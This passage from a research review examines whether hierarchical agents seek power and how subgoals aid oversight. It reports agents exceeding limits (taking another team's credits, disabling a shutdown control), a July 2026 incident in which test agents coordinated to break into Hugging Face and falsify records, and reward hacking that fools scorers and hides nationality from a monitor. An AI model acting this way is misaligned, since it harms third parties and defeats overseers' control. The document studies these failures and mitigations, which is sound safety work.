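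For a language-model agent that repairs software, passing the tests could correspond to reaching the end of the level. If the tests passed in training exactly when the agent had fixed the bug, the agent would get the same reward whether it had learned to fix bugs or to pass tests. If it later faced a faulty test that passed only while the bug was still there, an agent that had learned to pass tests would leave the bug in place. Brown and Young's work suggests that the outcome could depend on earlier stages of training as well as the latest one. They point out that developers also train modern language models in several stages, but their experiments with small maze agents don't establish whether early goals persist in the same way in those models.

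## Does control over subgoals lead agents to seek power or exceed their task?

An agent can do harm by pursuing the wrong goal, such as passing tests instead of fixing bugs, or by pursuing the right goal in a harmful way. Some intermediate outcomes, such as more money, more computing power or access to more systems, help with almost any task. These are called *instrumental subgoals*, and the worry is that agents free to set their own subgoals will repeatedly choose them. Two experiments and a serious incident in July 2026 show that agents sometimes exceed their task in this way. But none of these cases provides a comparison between agents that differ only in how much control they have over their subgoals.

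### Why different goals can lead to the same subgoals

Suppose one robot delivers parcels, a second waters plants and a third counts birds. None can finish its job if its battery runs out or someone switches it off, so staying charged and staying on help all three, even though nobody rewarded them for either. In training for empowerment, by contrast, designers reward control directly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument well known under the name *instrumental convergence*. Its first step is that certain intermediate outcomes make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. The second is that agents capable of working this out will therefore tend to pursue those outcomes. Much of the dispute is about how to get from the first step, which concerns goals and environments, to a conclusion about agents.

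Instrumental subgoals can be sensible, as when a robot recharges its battery. They become a safety problem when the agent takes resources that belong to someone else, bypasses a restriction or stops people from switching it off.

### One room or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized the first step in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). As a simple illustration, a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to room X, and the right path leads to a hall from which the robot can enter room A, B or C. Once in a room, it stays there permanently and collects that room's reward at every step. There is no discounting, so only the final room matters.

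Suppose we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right is best whenever that room is A, B or C, which happens with probability 3/4.

The result doesn't depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. Room X has the highest reward in 6 of them, and a room on the right has it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They prove that if one set of possible endings contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

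They define the *power* of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for a given reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, and scales the rest to an average per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and γ approaches 1, room X has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get the reward there. The hall on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

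The same reasoning applies if being switched off takes the place of room X. If staying on leaves n other endings within reach, the probability that one of them is best is n/(n + 1), or 99.9% for n = 999. Turner and colleagues also apply their theorem to the video game *Pac-Man*. In one position, turning left lets a ghost end the game, while other directions leave thousands of endings open. For most reward functions, the best policy therefore avoids dying immediately, even though most of these functions are unrelated to the game's real score.

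### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem counts reward functions, but designers don't choose them at random. A designer who gives room X a reward of 1 and every other room 0 gets a robot that always goes left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The count looks less alarming for a goal-conditioned agent. If its goals are spread evenly over the four rooms, it goes right three times out of four only because three of the rooms are there. Each time, it heads for one room and has no use for the other two on that side. The case for worrying about shutdown is stronger, because being switched off rules out every other ending.

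The proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the main conclusions carry over to trained agents. Power-seeking in their sense means keeping options open, which their robot can do in an empty building. They add that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in this way takes power away from others.

Seeking power can even be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example with two actions. The first leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power depends on the average size of the rewards, whereas the probability depends only on how often an action is best. An action that is much better for a few goals but slightly worse for most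 can therefore lead to the state with more power.

The theorem does not require a hierarchy. An optimal flat agent at the fork goes right for the same reward functions as an optimal agent that first sets "reach the hall" as a subgoal. Subgoals can change how soon an agent finds the right-hand path. If a designer offers the high-level policy only room X as a subgoal, this removes the tendency to go right, whatever the reward.

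### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument beyond optimal policies. An agent is *retargetable* if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If more settings lead it to the larger set of outcomes than to the smaller one, it will tend to end up in the larger set even if it makes poor decisions.

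At the fork, an agent that always chooses the room with the second-highest reward still goes right in 18 of the 24 orders, as does an agent that always chooses the one with the lowest reward. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that always turns left regardless of its rewards, because that agent is not retargetable.

Whether a trained neural network resembles the first two agents or the third depends on its training. The count gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but training may produce some behaviours much more easily than others. Brown and Young's maze agents, for instance, usually responded more to shape than to colour and kept some preference for earlier goals.

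Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) claim in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that training on long tasks encourages agents to plan towards distant outcomes, including through instrumental subgoals. A plausible mechanism is that an agent that first secures a charger or a password may succeed more often on a task of 300 decisions, so training reinforces the habit. Such preparation rarely helps on a task of three decisions. But the habit may only be as general as the training tasks. An agent that learned to fetch a password when a task needed one would not necessarily collect passwords elsewhere, unless it had also misgeneralised its goal. Testing the claim would require training the same agent on short and long versions of the same tasks, then comparing its behaviour on new ones.

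### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that leave more choices open later. The last of these agrees with Turner's result. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

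A bias of this kind can be real but small. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin flip between C and D, and its values for the four outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. All three choices have the same average value, but the coin flip is less likely to have a very high value because it averages two outcomes. It is therefore the best choice with probability 7/24, or about 29%, rather than one third. The agent is slightly biased against the coin flip, but knowing this would hardly help predict its next choice.

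Another objection is that options can't always be ranked by power without knowing the agent's final goals. A key that opens both the workshop and the library gives more power than one that opens only the library, whatever the agent wants. But if one key opens only the workshop and the other only the library, which one gives more power depends on what the agent wants to do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little because of this ranking problem. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

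In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim that rational agents must protect their goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to something it wants. This conflicts with the bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes. One possible reply is that the agent makes the choice while it still has the goal. If it wants to water the plants, it can foresee that a change of goal would leave them dry, which gives it a reason to prevent the change. This reply applies only to agents that plan that far ahead and treat their future goals as something they can influence.

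*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the argument for existential risk requires a strong version of convergence, in which agents seek enough power to disempower humanity. Neither the informal case nor theorems like Turner's, Thorstad argues, establish that version. In the fork example, the robot's preference for three rooms over one doesn't show that it would try to take over the building.

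### InstrumentalEval

These arguments make competing predictions about real systems, so researchers have started to measure how often language models behave as if they had instrumental subgoals. He, Li and colleagues introduced a test for this, InstrumentalEval, in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). It contains 76 tasks in six categories:

- evading shutdown
- hacking computer systems
- running copies of itself
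- hiding unwanted behaviour
- appearing aligned for strategic reasons
- deceiving people

A second language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of such reasoning. The *instrumental rate* is the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the test to find out whether reinforcement learning makes this behaviour more common. They compared 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

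| Point in training | Instrumental rate |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate had already risen before reinforcement learning began, and it fell well below its starting level by the end. Of the 76 tasks, the behaviour appeared only in the first version on 13 and only in the final version on 3. If there had been no real change, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only its first and final versions.

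The peak is less certain than the decline because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version. The researchers capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which could have lowered the later rates if the model had learned to reason for longer before stating what it would do. They found that harmful-sounding wording in the tasks did not explain the pattern.

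This result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always strengthens instrumental behaviour. It is a weaker test of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's claim, because the training rewarded checkable answers to self-contained problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training may narrow the model's behaviour to whatever produces correct answers, without creating the open-ended pressure to seek power that broader tasks might create.

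The experiment varied only the stage of training. InstrumentalEval also measures what a model writes about a scenario, so a high score shows reasoning that resembles the pursuit of instrumental subgoals but does not show that the model would act on it.

### When agents take a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models as agents on seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to prevent a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts included disabling a shutdown control or using an account with higher priority. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to discover it from files and tools.

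Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the main measure did not depend on the agent's account of what it had done. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The next table shows six of the eight versions, with 210 runs each.

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Other change | Runs with shortcut |
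|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | works | none | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | works | success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | works | none | 6.7% |
| Permitted | works | none | 8.1% |
| Permitted | works | shortcut doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Forbidden | blocked | none | 17.6% |

Agents used a permitted shortcut much less when it no longer helped with the task, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful. Telling them that success was critical had no effect. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, though agents still did not use the shortcut in most runs.

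The researchers reviewed the 86 runs and found that the agent took a shortcut meant to complete the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official procedure first. A typical agent thus seems to have started with an acceptable subgoal, failed, and replaced it with one that broke the rules. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

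Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of all shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In a small follow-up on blocked tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked. An agent may therefore be less likely to break a rule if it is officially allowed to give up.

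Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. They also warn against reading motives into a single action. Earlier tests had found high rates of shutdown resistance in a simple mathematics task, but a follow-up traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions.

The experiment shows how incentives, permission and the model affect whether an agent chooses a harmful subgoal. All ten models used the same simple agent program and could plan their own steps, so the experiment does not show whether agents would behave better if someone else set their subgoals.

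### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had assigned them to do so. The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software, and the instructions made clear that other approaches would not count. The main account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

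OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks they could not solve by the intended route, which was also blocked in the version of *Instrumental Choices* with the highest rate of shortcuts. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

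The agents' path from their assignment to the attack went through a series of subgoals:

1. Complete the assigned task.
2. Since the task looks impossible, get a passing score in some other way.
3. To fool the automated scorer, learn how it works.
4. To learn how it works, get access to Hugging Face, where records of other runs might contain clues.

Only the first came from the instructions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, whereas an early account by Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers to the test. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, also gives understanding the scorer as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain credentials and shared infrastructure. Obtaining credentials and infrastructure fits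 the classic description of an instrumental subgoal, since credentials would have helped with many different tasks.

The third subgoal depended on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. The agents could have passed within hours by submitting answers they had already worked out in an unintended way. A feasibility evaluator like the one Zhao and colleagues built would not have caught this error, because access to Hugging Face was reachable, even though it was unnecessary.

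The incident only partly fits the picture of an agent choosing subgoals to serve its own goal, because many agents received their subgoals from others. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. It acted much like an orchestrator, although no one had given it that role. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations. That might explain this behaviour, but the investigation did not cover training.

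The agents' written reasoning also does not suggest a general plan against people. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some tried to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An agent can do serious damage without such a motive if it treats a restriction as an obstacle to a passing score.

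These conclusions have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information from the report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to analyse most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had produced about 5% of the activity in the attack. Nearly all the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

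OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May and an outage to early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

### Separating the possible causes

The agents in the incident could choose their own subgoals, but they also had impossible tasks, large budgets, a persistent model and a way to recruit one another. Any of these may have been essential. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, but agents on the board were a small share of all those OpenAI had launched. The figure therefore doesn't show how often agents that choose their own subgoals exceed their task.

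A controlled experiment could use the blocked tasks from *Instrumental Choices* and give the same model its subgoals in three ways. A person would write them in advance, the model would choose them from a fixed list, or the model would write its own. All three agents would need the same tools, time and permissions, including access to the forbidden shortcut. Otherwise, the agents with fixed subgoals might behave better only because they had no way to misbehave.

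An agent given a fixed subgoal such as "prevent the service from slowing down" can still choose how to achieve it, and could do so by taking another team's credits. The experiment would therefore also have to vary how broad the subgoals are. If shortcuts became more common only when subgoals were broad, the cause would be the freedom left to the low-level policy, and having a person choose the subgoals would not be enough to prevent the shortcuts.

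## Can a hierarchy make an agent easier to oversee?

People could oversee a hierarchical agent by letting it choose its own subgoals and checking its choices. This should take less work than checking every primitive action, because the agent chooses far fewer subgoals. It would also leave the agent much more useful than if people had to write every subgoal. But a person who checks only the subgoals doesn't see how the agent carries them out.

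### A few choices for people to judge

Amodei and colleagues discuss an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a phone someone left behind. The robot could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every item. The general problem is *scalable oversight*, or how to get good behaviour from an agent when people can evaluate only a small part of what it does.

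"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning as one way to oversee an agent when people have limited time to evaluate it. People would judge only the few abstract choices at the top, while the lower levels learn from frequent subgoal rewards that don't require human time.

Suppose the robot issues 10,000 motor commands in a shift, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge one decision. Judging every command would take about 83 hours. If the same shift consists of 20 abstract choices, such as "clear the desk by the window", judging them all would take ten minutes.

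This saving depends on people being able to tell a good abstract choice from a bad one. It also depends on sub-agents earning their subgoal reward only when they have actually finished; otherwise someone will have to check their work as well. A robot that earns its subgoal reward when its camera detects no mess could cover the mess up. Even a sub-agent that does finish may cause damage on the way, like the robot that broke the vase.

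Earlier experiments support part of the proposal. Hierarchical Actor-Critic, for example, learned several robot tasks from a reward that indicated only whether the task had succeeded. But a program calculated that reward, so the experiments don't show how much human effort a hierarchy saves or how much harm people would overlook. A direct test would give a flat agent and a hierarchical agent the same 500 human judgements, then compare their success and the damage they caused. The flat agent should also have a model that predicts human judgements from signals that take less human effort to collect, which Amodei and colleagues suggest as another route to scalable oversight.

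A hierarchy also saves reviewers effort only while the top level makes few choices. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed over 580 hours to read the 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged in the July 2026 incident.

### Subgoals in words and in numbers

People must understand a subgoal to judge it before the agent acts. Klissarov and colleagues caution that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. In FeUdal Networks, for example, a subgoal is a list of numbers, and someone has to watch the agent to find out what the numbers mean. That meaning can also change as training continues.

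*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2019) uses language for the subgoals instead. A person can read "put the red ball beside the box" and object before the robot moves. HIRO's subgoals fall between these two cases because they are lists of numbers, each standing for a known quantity such as a position.

Subgoals expressed in words are easier to read but less precise. "Beside the box" doesn't specify which side, how fast to move or what to do about a cup in the way, so the low-level policy determines all of this. Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to functions in a computer program, which a programmer can use without knowing how they work. They add that such abstractions can make the broad picture clearer while hiding important details. An overseer who reads only the subgoals may therefore miss harmful details of how the agent carries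 them out.

A designer could also train a classifier to translate learned subgoals into words, but the translation may be imprecise. In work by Kobayashi and colleagues, the internal code for a colour made a simulated ant only somewhat more likely to reach that colour, so a label such as "go to red" would have poorly predicted what the ant did next.

### Does a stated subgoal predict the behaviour?

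A subgoal written in plain words can mislead an overseer in two ways. The agent may not do what the text describes, which people can measure by counting how often it reaches its stated subgoals. The text may also leave out something that influences the agent's decisions. To detect this, researchers have to change the suspected influence and see whether the behaviour changes.

HiPER shows why neither kind of match is guaranteed. It gets no reward for reaching its written subgoals, so a higher success rate doesn't show that its actions follow those subgoals more closely.

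*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested for a hidden influence in a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model wrote an intermediate text that people could read, although it did not set subgoals. This text summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, and the model then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A second language model read each summary and lowered the reward for any mention of nationality.

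The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its summaries almost never triggered a penalty. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, so it was still using nationality to make decisions.

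The summaries conveyed the information through their tone. The agent described the debt-to-income ratio as very low for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but warned that the small margin needed careful consideration for an English teacher with identical finances. Each summary looks reasonable by itself, so a reader would have to compare many of them to notice the pattern.

The monitor's penalty may not have caused the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded it in the tone instead. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Subgoals written in a hierarchy could also carry hidden information if both levels learn from the same outcome, because the low-level policy could learn to respond to wording that seems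 unimportant to people.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the September release of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

### Subgoals with a safety cost

People don't have to read every subgoal if they can define in advance what makes a state unsafe. A designer can give unsafe states a *cost*, separate from the reward, and set a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode. The agent then has to maximize its reward within that limit. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) applies this idea to both levels of a hierarchy. Its method, ITES, builds on HRAC, which keeps subgoals within reach.

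The high-level policy learns to choose subgoals z that minimise

L = −Q(s, z, g) + β₁D(s, z) − β₂C(z, s) + λQ_cost(s, z, g)

where s is the current state and g is the final goal. The terms work as follows:

- −Q(s, z, g) favours subgoals that lead to more task reward.
- β₁D(s, z) is HRAC's penalty for subgoals that are too far away.
- −β₂C(z, s) favours subgoals that look safe. C is a network's estimate of the probability that the subgoal is a safe state, based on what the agent can observe from s.
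- λQ_cost(s, z, g) penalises subgoals after which the agent expects high costs during the rest of the episode.

The designers choose β₁ and β₂ by hand, while λ adjusts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + Q_cost − d)

The weight rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below the limit, but it never drops below zero. In a made-up example with β₂ = 1, the agent can reach either of two subgoals and chooses the one with the lower loss.

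| Subgoal | Q | C | Q_cost | Loss if λ = 0 | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a wall | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | −10.2 | −6.2 |
| Middle of the corridor | 8 | 0.9 | 10 | −8.9 | −7.9 |

With λ at 0, the agent takes the risky subgoal because that subgoal has a higher expected reward. Once λ reaches 0.1, the agent prefers the corridor. The loss makes unsafe subgoals less attractive but does not rule them out.

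Gorbov and colleagues added the last term because, with the safety estimate C alone, the high-level policy could learn to choose a place that was safe but behind an obstacle, so the low-level policy struggled to reach it.

The route to a safe subgoal can still be unsafe, for example if a robot accelerates too hard on the way. ITES therefore trains a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. During training, the agent uses this model to simulate a random number of steps towards the subgoal, and the low-level policy receives a penalty if the resulting state looks unsafe. Checking every simulated step worked less well, which the researchers attributed to unstable training and accumulated prediction errors. These checks shape what the agent learns, but the algorithm doesn't block unsafe actions when the agent takes them.

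### What the safety terms achieved

The main tests used a simulated ant in two mazes and a robot arm with seven joints. The ant's episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and each step it spent too close to a wall added 1 to the cost. The arm had to push an object to a target, and each step the object spent in a hazardous area added to the cost. The table shows the success rate and average cost at the end of training for ITES and two flat methods with cost limits, SafeDreamer and CUP.

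| Task | Cost limit | ITES | SafeDreamer | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88%, cost 15 | 0%, cost 13 | 0%, cost 7 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35%, cost 183 | 0%, cost 216 | 0%, cost 104 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42%, cost 13 | 0%, cost 7 | 1%, cost 46 |

The flat agents had low costs in the C-shaped maze because they mostly stood still. Their reward depended on the distance to the goal, and going round an obstacle meant moving away from the goal first. The best flat method in this maze practised on easier intermediate goals and succeeded in 38% of attempts, but at an average cost of 84.

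Comparing ITES with another hierarchical agent gives better evidence of what its safety terms contribute. Gorbov and colleagues gave HRAC an adaptive penalty for expected safety costs, but no world model or estimate of which subgoals were safe. Both agents succeeded in about 90% of attempts in the C-shaped maze, but ITES's safety cost was 42% lower. On shorter navigation tasks, where flat agents can also succeed, ITES earned the highest rewards and stayed within the limit.

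The results for the C-shaped maze don't fit the claim that ITES met its cost limit in every training run. The average cost over five runs was 15.2, with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 averaging 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above about 14. ITES did meet its limit in the W-shaped maze, but that limit was generous, since the ant still spent an average of 183 steps too close to a wall.

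The researchers also removed the safety terms from one level at a time. Using safety terms only at the high level reduced costs substantially, but the results varied more because the ant could break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal. Adding the low-level terms reduced both the costs and the variation.

The agent also has to learn which states are dangerous, partly by entering them. After 30,000 random steps in the C-shaped maze, its safety estimate recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 steps to become competent. The costs in the table come from the end of training, so they exclude those incurred earlier. The method also can't protect anything the designer left out of the cost function, such as a vase the agent might break.

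### Putting the cost in the policy that acts

SPEIS, a method that Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, puts the safety cost only in the policy that chooses primitive actions. This policy learns to maximise

Q(s, a, g) − λQ_cost(s, a, g) − α KL(π(· | s, g) ‖ π(· | s, z))

The first two terms balance the task reward against each action's expected costs, using a weight λ that adjusts much as it does in ITES. The KL term measures how much the policy's actions for the final goal g differ from its actions for a nearby subgoal z. Reducing this difference teaches the policy to set out for a distant goal as it would for a nearby one.

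A second policy, which has no safety term of its own, chooses these subgoals. It tries to choose places that make the harder half of the journey as easy as possible, and it learns from states the acting policy has visited. Across several kinds of simulated robots and vehicles, Angulo and colleagues report an average collision rate of 3% and an average success rate above 80%, comparable to the best existing methods.

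The cost applies to every action, so a dangerous route lowers the value the policy is trained to maximise, even if it ends somewhere safe. But SPEIS uses subgoals only in training. After training, the agent pursues the final goal directly, so an overseer has no subgoals to inspect or veto. A method can therefore use subgoals to make an agent safer without making it easier to understand.

Safe HIRO combines subgoals with a layer that replaces each proposed action with a safe one. According to Angulo and colleagues, methods of this kind need a lot of computing time at every step. When Gorbov and colleagues compared Safe HIRO with ITES on a driving task, ITES earned a reward of 750 and Safe HIRO earned 216. Safe HIRO had the lower safety cost, partly because its cost signal was more detailed and included the distance to the walls.

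### MONA: approval without waiting for the outcome

A safety cost covers only dangers that the designer can define. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) addresses harmful plans that nobody has foreseen. It targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that require at least two steps, where no single step would be enough.

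In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that may follow:

maximise r(s, a) + γV(s′)

An early step that makes later rewards easier to get therefore becomes more likely, even if it does so by deceiving the scorer. MONA removes the later rewards and puts a judgement in their place:

maximise r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must give this approval without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer.

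Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing those tests. With made-up numbers, the choice of tests could look like this:

| Choice of tests | Overseer's rating | Later reward | Ordinary total | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but far too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct and thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

In this example, which has no discounting, ordinary training favours the easy tests. MONA gives the agent no incentive to prefer them, even though the overseer hasn't noticed anything wrong. If the overseer values thoroughness even slightly, MONA rewards better tests.

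MONA does not need a hierarchy, but its steps can be abstract actions, such as writing a whole program. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, because MONA can't prevent hacks within a single step. For example, an agent could, in one step, write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It would also benefit from persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

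### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The first experiment used the programming task from the example, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. A language model rated the agent's tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests and code that passed them, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA agents earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both kinds of agent had tried the hack during training. The paper plots these results for ten runs of each method but doesn't give exact success rates. The researchers had to tell the agent to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

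In the second experiment, the loan task, MONA trained the agent's summaries only on the monitor's rating and not on whether the later decision was correct. The agent's score was close to the best possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality barely affected the result. Both methods had the same monitor, so the improvement came from how training used the monitor's ratings.

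The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing two others into the hole. The agent learned to do this when trained with a long horizon, but not when trained with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with PPO. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

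### When the overseer lacks foresight

A MONA agent relies on its overseer to judge future consequences, so an overseer with poor foresight can leave it unable to do the task. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox by calculating perfect approval from the values of an agent that behaved as intended, then adding increasing amounts of random error. As the error grew, the agent failed more often unless its training also counted rewards several steps ahead. But a longer horizon gave it more opportunity to learn the camera trick. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating. This would be harder on a real task, because people might not recognise the cheating when it starts.

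Training an agent on an overseer's ratings also discards good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who rated the move poorly would have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward almost by definition. In January 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

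The hacking can return if an overseer with poor foresight looks at outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of a model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to express nationality through tone, because this influenced the fixed model's decision. Asking better forecasters can fail in a similar way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer that the agent was cheating.

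In the safest form of approval, the overseer judges whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. In a less restrictive form, the overseer judges how useful the step seems if the agent will continue the work. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. If the overseer instead waits for the real result and calculates the approval from it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

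### Replacing the overseer with a learned judge

People can't rate every step of a long training run, so a practical version of MONA would probably need a model to do some of the rating. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and Heath used the difference between the two estimates as the approval.

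In the best reported run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at almost everything also has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training could make it more useful or bring the cheating back, and Heath's results don't show which would happen.

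### Who proposes, approves and scores

These designs address different problems, so a developer could combine them. An overseer could rate each written subgoal before seeing its outcome, while a safety cost discourages dangerous routes between subgoals. The combination would still depend on how well the overseer can foresee a subgoal's consequences, whether the agent's behaviour matches its subgoals, and whether the safety cost includes the relevant dangers.

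| Design | Who proposes subgoals or steps | Who approves them | What scores them | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
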